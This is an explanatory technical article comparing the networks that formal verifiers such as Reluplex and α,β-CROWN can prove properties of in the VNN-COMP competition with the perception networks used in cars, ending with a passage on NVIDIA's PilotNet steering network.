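# How far formally verified neural networks are from the perception models that cars run

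## What it means to verify a network, and what a driving perception model does

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by constants, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. Training on examples sets these constants, called parameters, and a large network has many millions of them. Engineers don't choose the parameters one by one, so they can't read off from them what the network will do on a new input. Testing checks the network's answers on a selection of inputs, while a proof covers the whole set, including inputs that no tester thought of trying.

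Such proofs would clearly be useful in cars, which use neural networks to turn camera images into a description of the road. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network can label a picture differently after changes too small for a person to notice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a car whose vision unit fails to recognise pedestrians. Tools called verifiers can produce proofs against this kind of failure, and researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in a public competition, VNN-COMP. The networks that these tools handle are mostly not the kind that cars run, and the size of the gap depends on what one measures.

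### Instances and outcomes

A verifier works on one instance at a time. An instance consists of one network, one set of allowed inputs, one required condition on the output, and a time limit. With f for the network, P for the condition on the input and Q for the condition on the output, Cordeiro and colleagues write the property as:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A verifier can reach three outcomes. It can prove the property, meaning that the property holds for every allowed input. It can falsify the property by finding a counterexample, an allowed input for which the output condition fails. Or it can run out of time or precision and leave the instance unresolved. Some instances stay unresolved even on networks designed for easy proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe running α,β-CROWN, the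 tool that won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 instances from six such image classifiers. After 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 were still undecided.

P and Q have to be formulas, which is a severe restriction for cameras. The oldest standard benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its five inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so its engineers could write rules directly. One rule is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The inputs of a camera network are pixel values, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the picture contains a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues point out more generally that the set of inputs a network will meet in operation usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common workaround is to take pictures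 from a data set and make a claim about the small region around each one.

That claim is local robustness. For a chosen picture x and a perturbation radius ε:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value, so limiting it to ε lets every value change independently by up to ε. A radius of 1/255 allows one step up or down on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Even this radius allows far too many pictures to test them all. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and if each can take three settings, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures to try, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

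The formula requires only that the label at x stay the same, not that it be right, so benchmark designers normally start from pictures that the network classifies correctly. Rain, glare or a car that has moved half a metre changes many pixels by far more than 1/255, so the proof does not cover the resulting pictures. The formula also concerns only one picture, while a driving network that processes 53 frames per second takes in about 190,000 an hour. Hardly any of those will lie within 1/255 of a picture that somebody verified beforehand.

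### A worked example

Most verifiers start with bound propagation: they compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on the values in each layer, from the input to the output. The simplest version uses plain intervals. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, each of them a ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

a = max(0, x + 2)
b = max(0, x)

The network has two classes with scores A = a and B = b + 0.5, and it picks the class with the higher score. At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 0.5, so the label is A. Let ε be 1, so x can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The property to prove is that A stays above B throughout this range.

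The usual interval rule, set out in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), keeps a centre and a radius for each value. A layer multiplies the centres by its weights and the radii by the absolute values of those weights. The input has centre 0 and radius 1, so x + 2 has centre 2 and radius 1 and lies between 1 and 3. Because x + 2 is always positive, the first neuron is stable, meaning that its ReLU leaves the value unchanged and the verifier can replace the neuron with the straight line x + 2. The second neuron is unstable because its input lies between −1 and 1 and so can have either sign. Its output lies between 0 and 1.

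| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| b | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Score A | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Score B | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| A − B | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The property is true, since A is always at least 0.5 above B, but the intervals cannot prove it. They are exact in every row except the last, which is the row the proof needs. Its lower limit of −0.5 comes from pairing the smallest A, which occurs at x = −1, with the largest B, which occurs at x = 1. No single x produces both, but intervals do not record that a and b depend on the same input.

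There are two ways to recover the proof. The first is to bound the unstable neuron more tightly. For x between −1 and 1, b is at most (x + 1)/2, and using this line as the upper bound instead of 1 gives A − B ≥ x/2 + 1, which is at least 0.5. The second is to treat x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases. In each case b is a straight line, so plain intervals are enough. Branch and bound repeats this splitting until every case is decided.

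Case splitting takes little work with one unstable neuron but is infeasible with a hundred thousand. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a network with N ReLU units can have up to 2 to the power N on/off patterns. Stable neurons don't add to that count, so the number of unstable neurons is a better measure of difficulty than the total. Loose bounds inflate this number by making stable neurons look unstable. In small networks for reading handwritten digits, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) found that naive interval bounds overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by 128.5 percent, and a refined version by less than 36.8 percent. Bounds get looser with depth, which is a problem for perception networks because they have many layers.

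Developers can also change the network to suit the method. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but they trained networks for which the bounds are tight. This is called certified training, and it usually lowers accuracy. Among the six classifiers in the 60,000-instance run, one trained for a radius of 2/255 labels 83.5 percent of its test pictures correctly and has proofs of robustness for 66.0 percent. Its counterpart for 8/255 labels 57.2 percent correctly and has proofs for 35.5 percent. These are small pictures with only ten possible labels, and a carmaker could hardly accept such low accuracy in exchange for a proof.

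### How VNN-COMP works

Most of the public evidence on what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP. Anyone may propose a benchmark, a set of related instances, and the teams that enter tools vote on which benchmarks count. In 2026, the regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, with 3,373 instances in total. Six others formed an extended track with 245 instances.

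Each instance consists of two files and a time limit. The network comes in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the property in VNN-LIB, a language for inequalities over inputs and outputs. The property file describes a counterexample, in which each input value lies within its limits and some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If no input meets all these conditions, the property holds. The network file is separate from the property so that tools can work on the model developers deploy, but the verified model and the deployed one don't match exactly. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that networks normally run in finite-precision arithmetic while verifiers often treat them as functions of exact real numbers, and that ONNX itself has no formal definition of what its operations compute. In a car, the trained model must also be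 translated into code for the car's own chip, and a proof about the ONNX file does not automatically hold for that code.

The organisers run all tools on rented Amazon machines of similar cost. Teams choose between a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics card, one with a 16 GB card and one with a 24 GB card. The time limits for the instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this, at 11.5 and 15 hours. Six hours allows a little under two minutes for each of the 186 instances in ACAS Xu. "Unresolved" therefore means that a tool did not settle an instance within minutes on one mid-sized machine, and a longer run might settle it.

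A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and no answer earns zero. The tool NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and scored zero on it. The penalty is so large because a verifier is useful only if it is sound, meaning it never reports a proof of a false property.

The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on the submitted input and seeing whether the output breaks the condition. In 2026 they tightened this check, so the input must now respect its limits exactly, and a violation that shows up only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. They have no such check for proofs, so a reported proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues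 name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

In 2026, on a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT kept its points. But the benchmark's proposers had filtered out pictures with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. For both reasons, 123 is the safer figure. Another entrant, SobolBox, infers from samples that a property holds. Its developer describes those results as unsound, but they can still appear in a column headed "verified".

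A benchmark's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool proved its properties. Organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, however little it achieved. In 2026, α,β-CROWN received 100 on a traffic-sign benchmark with 36 counterexamples and no proofs. Across the competition, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, about 94 percent, but 1,182 of those answers were counterexamples. Nearly a third of all instances came from the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Proposers also shrink networks until some tool can handle them and discard instances that are too easy. The share of proofs in a benchmark reflects that selection and does not generalise to other networks of the same type.

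### What a car's perception network outputs

An image classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The networks in a car have to produce something closer to a map. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page lists three tasks for the networks that process single cameras: semantic segmentation, object detection and monocular depth estimation. InsideEVs' *What's Behind Tesla's Neural Network For Autopilot And Self-Driving?* quotes a fuller version of the text, which describes a second group, bird's-eye-view networks. These combine the video from all cameras to output the road layout, static infrastructure and 3D objects as seen from above.

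Object detection produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a type and a confidence score, and the length of the list varies with the scene. A robustness property must therefore specify which box in the changed picture corresponds to which box in the original, how far a box may move, and whether a phantom box counts as a failure. For a picture of only 52 by 52 pixels, a simplified detector in VNN-COMP outputs 21,125 numbers, which describe 845 candidate boxes. The property proposed for it requires at least one box to still report the same object with enough confidence. This is a reasonable start, but it permits any number of phantom boxes.

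Segmentation assigns a label, such as road, pavement or vehicle, to every pixel. Local robustness then becomes one condition per pixel, and whoever specifies the property has to decide whether one changed label at the edge of a kerb violates it. Detecting lane lines and road edges is often a special case of segmentation. *Tesla Autopilot Technology Architecture Interpretation* (2021), from the trade publication 42how, describes separate outputs for road-line segmentation and road-edge detection, both computed from a merged view from all cameras.

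Depth estimation gives a distance for every pixel rather than a class, so the property to verify is that if the input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most some δ. An engineer has to choose δ before a network can pass or fail, and an error of one metre has different consequences at five metres than at eighty. Occupancy estimation divides the space around the car into cells and predicts which of them contain something. *NVAutoNet* (2024), a multi-camera network from the chipmaker NVIDIA, predicts obstacles, free space and parking spaces, and runs at the 53 frames per second used above on the company's driving computer.

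Reading signs and traffic lights comes closest to ordinary classification, once another part of the system has found them. But the system must also work out which lane a light governs, because a red light matters only if it applies to the car's own lane. 42how describes a component that links lights to lanes.

These tasks usually share most of one network. As 42how explains, on-board computers cannot run a separate network for each task, so a common backbone extracts general visual features and a small "head" for each task uses them. Verifying a property of the lane-line output alone therefore still requires bounds through the entire backbone.

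### Measures of distance

The table lists eight measures of how far a verified network is from one in a car, with a reason not to rely on each measure alone. The competition results are the ones Ladner and colleagues report for 2026.

| Measure | What it records | Why it does not suffice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Number of constants that training sets | Tools settled all 32 instances in a benchmark with networks of up to 67 million parameters, but those networks have two inputs. |
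| Unstable neurons | ReLU units whose input can take either sign over the allowed inputs | The count changes with ε and with the bounding method, so a network has no fixed value. |
| Input size | Number of values the network takes in | An instance can hold nearly all of them fixed, as in VGG-16 instances where a single pixel varies. |
| Effective input dimension | Number of input values that may vary in the instance | Few inputs can still be hard: only two of 13 tools proved anything about a controller with six. |
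| Layer types | Operations the network uses, such as convolution or attention | Tools accept vision transformers, but the benchmark's examples have two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters. |
| Output and task | What the output numbers stand for | The competition's simplified detector has a real detector's output format on a much smaller backbone. |
| Strength of the property | Size of the allowed change and strictness of the output condition | Tools proved 93 of 100 instances about camera movement, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. |
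| Outcome | Proved, falsified or unresolved | Four tools settled all six instances of a benchmark with 1.2 million varying inputs, every time with a counterexample. |

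## 2017 to 2022: what verifiers could prove, from 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that could prove properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. According to the *Reluplex* paper, earlier methods could only analyse networks about a tenth of that size. Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm that finds numbers satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex alone can't handle a ReLU, because max(0, x) isn't linear.

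Reluplex checks a property by searching for a counterexample. It combines the network, the allowed inputs and the opposite of the property into one list of conditions, and gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, explains that Reluplex lets these two variables be inconsistent temporarily. It finds values that satisfy the linear conditions, then corrects the ReLUs whose output doesn't match their input. If the corrections don't produce a solution, it splits a ReLU into its two cases. If no case has a solution, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

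In the same small network, class A scores x + 2 and class B scores b + 0.5, where b = max(0, x) and x lies between −1 and 1. B's score reaches A's only if b is at least x + 1.5. The solution x = −1, b = 0.5 satisfies the linear conditions, but a ReLU with input −1 outputs 0. Correcting b to 0 breaks the condition that b be at least x + 1.5. Reluplex could now split the ReLU, but it can prove the property without a split by deriving tighter bounds. Since x is at most 1, b is also at most 1, and because b must be at least x + 1.5, x is at most −0.5. The ReLU's input is therefore negative, so b must be 0 and x must be at most −1.5, which is outside its range. *Reluplex* lists this derivation of bounds among the details crucial to the algorithm's speed.

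The ACAS Xu benchmark applies ten properties to 45 networks. Four of the properties apply to all 45 and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds per instance, and three of them (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 instances in under three seconds. A few instances are still hard. On one of them, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT needed about 13 seconds, and eight of the 13 tools gave no answer. Some of the gain since 2017 comes from graphics cards rather than better algorithms.

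These proofs cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so they are more useful than proofs of robustness around a single recorded picture, but they apply only to the listed rules. In the 2026 competition, another 50 instances tested networks from the same family for monotonicity, the property that an output moves in one direction as an input rises. Four tools found a counterexample to every instance.

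### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution to such a problem is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Let each variable be a network input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One ReLU can then test the clause above:

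max(0, r − p − q)

This equals 1 if r is true and both p and q are false, which is the only choice that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other choice. But the inputs are real numbers, so a verifier might also try 0.5, which is neither true nor false. A second expression rules this out for each variable x:

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

The second expression is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The network adds up all the clause tests in one output and all the second expressions in another. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

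NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual instances are much easier. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a competition benchmark from puzzles of this kind, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each. In 2026 four tools answered all 100 instances correctly. Two others, NNV and N2v, found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 proofs.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the network computes the same function. A 2026 benchmark of 120 instances mixed rewritten networks with their originals, which came from ACAS Xu and small image classifiers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120, but PyRAT, which had solved all of ACAS Xu, settled 94, and N2v settled 33.

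### The first competitions

The image networks in the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, took small images as input. MNIST has grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 input values. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The competition's MNIST networks have layers of 256 ReLU units, and in 2022 they ranged from 512 to about 1,500 units in total, according to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. The CIFAR-10 networks of OVAL21, a benchmark that continued a set from 2020, have 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 ReLU units.

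OVAL21 used a separate radius for each picture to make every instance hard but not hopeless. One search found the largest radius at which a standard attack failed to produce a counterexample. Another found the smallest radius at which a fast bounding method could not produce a proof. The instance's radius was two thirds of the way from the smaller of these to the larger.

Exact methods could barely handle images of this size. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) compared two ways of computing the full set of values a layer can take. On the largest of three MNIST networks, the older method, which describes the set as a polytope (a many-sided solid), ran out of memory at the two larger perturbation sizes, where the newer method took 477 and 1,523 seconds.

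From 2021 the competition used common file formats. Twelve teams took part that year (Bak, Liu and Johnson, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and properties grew in size and complexity every year, and companies submitted some of the benchmarks.

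### How the leading method works

α,β-CROWN, which has led the competition since 2021, computes a guaranteed lower limit on the margin, meaning the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one. If that limit is above zero for every wrong class, the network is robust on that instance. The method combines ideas from a series of papers, three of which gave it its name.

**Straight lines in place of ReLUs.** Let z be the input of an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u as its lower and upper limits. Then for any slope α between 0 and 1:

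αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. With l = −1 and u = 1, it is (z + 1)/2, the line that made the proof work in the earlier example. The lower line passes through the origin.

**Passing the lines backward (CROWN).** The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The verifier replaces each unstable ReLU in this sum with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. Either replacement can only reduce the total, so the result is still a valid lower limit. It is also a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier can repeat the step, layer by layer, until only the input values remain:

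margin ≥ w · x′ + c

Here w holds one weight per input value and c is a constant. If each input value may differ by up to ε from the original picture x, the lowest value of the right-hand side is:

w · x + c − ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

When two neurons depend on the same pixel, their contributions meet in a single weight during the backward pass and can cancel before the verifier computes the worst case. Plain intervals don't allow this. The method needs l and u for each unstable neuron, and it usually gets them by running further backward passes from those neurons, which is one reason large networks take so much time and memory to verify. Müller and colleagues note that another group proposed a mathematically equivalent method, DeepPoly, at about the same time.

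**Adjusting the slopes (α).** Suppose the margin is 2·max(0, x) − x + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. With the lower line in place of the ReLU, the limit becomes:

margin ≥ (2α − 1)x + 0.1

The original CROWN picks a slope of 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, and either choice gives a limit of −0.9, which proves nothing. With α = 0.5, the x term cancels and the limit rises to 0.1, which is a proof. α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes in the network together by gradient ascent, changing them in small steps in the direction that raises the limit. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop the search at any time without risking a false proof.

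**Keeping track of splits (β).** In larger networks the errors of many unstable neurons add up, and even the best slopes may not be enough. The verifier then splits a neuron into its two cases. In the example, the ReLU outputs zero when x ≤ 0, so the margin is −x + 0.1. A backward pass that ignores the restriction on x would return −0.9, the value at x = 1, which is outside this case. β-CROWN therefore adds a term βx, with β at least 0. Because x is negative or zero, this term can't raise the total, so a lower limit on −x + βx + 0.1 is also a lower limit on the margin. With β = 1 the limit is 0.1.

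In a network with one input, a verifier can cut the range at zero. In an image network, a neuron's input mixes thousands of pixel values, so requiring that input to be negative cuts the set of allowed pictures at an angle. The β term includes this constraint in the backward pass, so the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case.

**Branch and bound on a graphics card.** The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases. It takes a batch, splits each case on one more neuron and computes new limits. It removes the cases whose limit is above zero, and the property is proved once the list is empty. Nearly all of this work is matrix arithmetic, so a graphics card can do it for many cases at once.

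*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) shows the effect of this change in a large comparison that used 79 networks from the verification literature and a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255. On 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances with ReLU networks, five tools that run on ordinary processors together settled 972, while three tools that use graphics cards settled 2,364. On MNIST the figures were 1,913 and 2,308 out of 2,500. König notes that the comparison is imperfect because a graphics card costs more and works on one instance at a time, while a processor can run a separate instance on each core. All three graphics-card tools settled only 1,048 of the CIFAR-10 instances that at least one of them settled, so the best single tool's score understates what the tools could settle together.

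Since 2022, the α,β-CROWN team has tightened the tool's bounds further with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for every real input but exclude some of the impossible combinations that the straight lines allow. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that derives such inequalities from cases the tool has already proved. A further addition discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records the developers' claim that this addition cut running time by more than half in proofs about the stability of controllers. The figure covers only that type of problem, so it doesn't show how much image networks gained.

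### Residual networks on small colour photographs

For the 2022 competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark to test how far verifiers could scale. It used five residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers, a design common in practical image recognition. One is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard model. The networks classify images from CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixels, 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes). The competition still uses three of them.

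The team found that pure certified training gave low accuracy and proofs so easy that plain intervals sufficed, while networks trained only against attacks were impossible to verify. They mixed the two, with a weight of 95 or 99 percent on the certified part. Müller and colleagues give these results at a radius of 1/255:

| Network | ReLU units | Labelled correctly | Also withstands an attack | Proved by CROWN alone |
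|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 medium | 55,460 | 54.6% | 40.4% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-100 large | 286,820 | 53.2% | 39.3% | 29.9% |
| TinyImageNet medium | 172,296 | 35.0% | 21.9% | 13.5% |

The large CIFAR-100 network has five times as many ReLU units as the medium one, but CROWN verifies almost the same share of images for both, so training evidently matters more here than size.

The 2022 report gives parameter counts of 10.1, 15.2 and 14.4 million for these three networks, but the 2026 report gives 2.5, 3.8 and 3.6 million. The older figures are each about four times the newer ones, and a 32-bit number takes up four bytes, so the older figures are probably file sizes in megabytes. The smaller counts are safer to use.

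The competition's instances come from the gap between the last two columns. They are pictures that the network labels correctly, that withstand the attack and that CROWN alone can't verify. For 2026 the proposers also left in about 18 percent with known counterexamples, to check the tools. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 instances in 2026, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. On TinyImageNet the best tool was Vibecheck, which Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant. It settled 178 of 200, one more than α,β-CROWN, with 139 proofs and 39 counterexamples. It also came within two instances of α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, so the scores don't merely reflect that α,β-CROWN's own team designed the benchmark.

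Almost all the difficulty lies in the proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline, found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet, nearly as many as the winners, but it proved nothing on either benchmark.

The solved shares of 80 and 89 percent apply only to the selected pictures. If tools prove the remaining pictures in the gap at the same rate as in the competition, about 37 percent of all CIFAR-100 test pictures and about 21 percent of TinyImageNet's would have both a correct label and a proof. These are rough estimates from the two reports, and most of the shortfall comes from pictures the networks misclassify. The radius is also the smallest in common use.

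Yonggang Luo and Jinyan Ma of the Chinese carmaker Changan Automobile also took part in the 2022 edition. They argued that most benchmarks dealt with image classification, whereas autonomous driving depends more on object detection and segmentation. They proposed two simplified versions of U-Net, a segmentation network, that separate a car from its background in images of 31 by 47 pixels. To avoid a separate condition for each pixel, they extended each network to output a single number, the count of pixels that keep their original label. The property required this count to stay above 1,314 out of 1,457 at a perturbation radius of 1/255 or 3/255.

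This makes segmentation manageable for existing tools, but it treats all pixels alike. Up to 142 pixels may change, and they could all lie together on one part of the car. The reference labels also came from the network itself and may be wrong. The 2026 competition no longer includes the benchmark.

### VGG-16: 138 million parameters

VGG-16 is an image classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR picture. It has 138,357,544 parameters, according to *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), and about 13.6 million neurons. It was the largest network in the competition by parameter count in both 2022 and 2026.

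Researchers had worked on VGG-16 before it appeared in the competition. In 2016, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* applied its search for misclassified variants to the network and published pairs of original and altered pictures. These pairs are counterexamples, so they can't prove robustness. The ImageStars work of 2020 started from a photograph and an attacked version that fools the network, and tried to prove that the network still answers correctly when only a certain percentage of the attack is applied, with a small tolerance on the percentage. Every pixel may change, but all of them change together along a single line between the two pictures, so the input effectively has one dimension.

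Stanley Bak proposed VGG-16 for the 2022 competition. He took photographs from different categories and randomly chose which input values could vary. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the number of values that vary ranges from one to all 150,528. The 2022 overview table lists a maximum of about 95,000 instead, and the 2026 benchmark still carries the 2022 label, so the widest instance may not cover the whole image.

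The narrow instances are much easier than the network's size suggests. VGG-16's first layer computes 64 values at each position from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one input value can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area grows in later layers, but only one input value varies, and if the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split that value's range into shorter pieces.

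VGG-16 also contains max pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, and verifiers handled them poorly for years. In König's comparison, the only CPU-based tool that accepted these layers settled 5 of 400 MNIST instances and none of 100 on CIFAR-10. The GPU-based tools settled 128 and 64. The nnenum tool, also from Bak's group, could analyse VGG-16 from 2022 because Bak had adopted code that rewrites each max pooling layer as several ReLU layers.

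By 2026 four tools could each prove most of the benchmark's 18 instances. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. No other tool settled any instance, and no tool found a counterexample. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds allow for arithmetic rounding errors, which could add up in a network of this size, so its 15 proofs are the most cautious count. The time limits average 20 minutes per instance, compared with 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 networks.

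The significance of these 18 proofs depends on their radii, which the benchmark's description omits. The description also omits how many instances vary one value and how many vary tens of thousands. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which were trained to be provable, the best tool left a fifth of the selected instances unresolved at a radius of 1/255. VGG-16 has far more neurons, and nothing in the description indicates that it was trained this way. A proof that covers 95,000 or more varying input values therefore probably uses a radius well below 1/255, at which nearly all neurons stay stable. The proofs show that tools can load a network with 138 million parameters and compute bounds through it within minutes, which the tools of 2017 could not do. They are not evidence that the same network could be verified at the radii used for small images.

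### Two inputs and 67 million parameters

The competition's two-level lattice (TLL) networks show more clearly that parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed them, and the largest has about 67 million parameters, half as many as VGG-16. Each network has two inputs, both between −2 and 2, and one output. The property to verify is that the output stays above, or below, a randomly chosen number. In 2026 five tools settled all 32 instances, proving the property in 20 and finding counterexamples in the other 12.

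A TLL network computes a function of a particular form:

f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in Sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x) )

Each ℓᵢ is a linear function of the two inputs, and each set Sⱼ selects some of these functions. The largest networks have 64 of each. A linear function has two slopes and a constant, so 192 numbers and the list of selections fully specify the function the network computes. The network has 67 million parameters because Ferlez stacked the separate computation paths into one fully connected network, the only form that many tools accept. Most of the resulting weights are zero.

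When a network has only two inputs, a verifier can also split the input space into small regions. Halving each side of the input square ten times yields about a million small squares, and a graphics card can bound the network's output over them in batches. This is impossible for a CIFAR image, because halving the range of each of its 3,072 values just once produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes. SobolBox, which only samples inputs, gave the right answer on all 32 of the two-input TLL instances but settled none of the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet instances.

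Ferlez and colleagues also wrote FastBATLLNN, a verifier that handles only these networks. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, which covers ReLU networks in general and any number of inputs.

The table compares the benchmarks by the best tool's results in 2026. The neuron counts for the last four rows come from the 2022 report.

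| Benchmark | Parameters | Neurons | Varying inputs | Proved | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 300 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| TLL | 17,000 to 67 million | 252 to 16,000 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 55,460 and 286,820 | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 172,296 | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 13.6 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

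The two benchmarks with the most parameters have no unresolved instances. The unresolved instances all involve networks with under 4 million parameters, where thousands of input values vary at once, each by up to 1/255. A car's camera network would resemble these harder cases in this respect, because noise or a change of light affects the whole picture.

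## 2016 to 2022: what cars ran, from single-camera networks to multi-camera networks

Carmakers rarely publish the networks in their cars, so the figures for these years vary in reliability. Some are carmakers' own statements, which outsiders usually cannot check. A few come from model files that anyone can download and measure. Others are estimates by people who extracted model files from their own cars' software.

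### PilotNet, a steering network with 250,000 parameters

NVIDIA's PilotNet is small enough to compare directly with the networks that verifiers could handle. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues trained it on less than a hundred hours of human driving (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). It takes a picture from one front camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It uses 1/r rather than r because r would be infinite on a straight road. In a test car it ran at 30 frames per second and steered about 98 percent of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

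The network receives a strip of the camera picture, 66 by 200 pixels in three colour planes, or 39,600 values. A fixed layer normalises them. Five convolutional layers then slide small filters over the picture, and three fully connected layers lead to the output. The maker gives totals of about 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections. The sizes of the layers reproduce both:

| Layer | Output | Units | Parameters |
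|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 5×5 filters | 24 maps of 31×98 | 72,912 | 1,824 |
| Convolution, 5×5 filters | 36 maps of 14×47 | 23,688 | 21,636 |
| Convolution, 5×5 filters | 48 maps of 5×22 | 5,280 | 43,248 |
| Convolution, 3×3 filters | 64 maps of 3×20 | 3,840 | 27,712 |
| Convolution, 3×3 filters | 64 maps of 1×18 | 1,152 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 100, 50 and 10 values | 160 | 120,860 |
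| Output | 1 value | 1 | 11 |

The network has 252,219 parameters. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the first layer needs only 1,824 parameters for its 72,912 units. Counting each weight once for every position where the network applies it gives 26.98 million connections.

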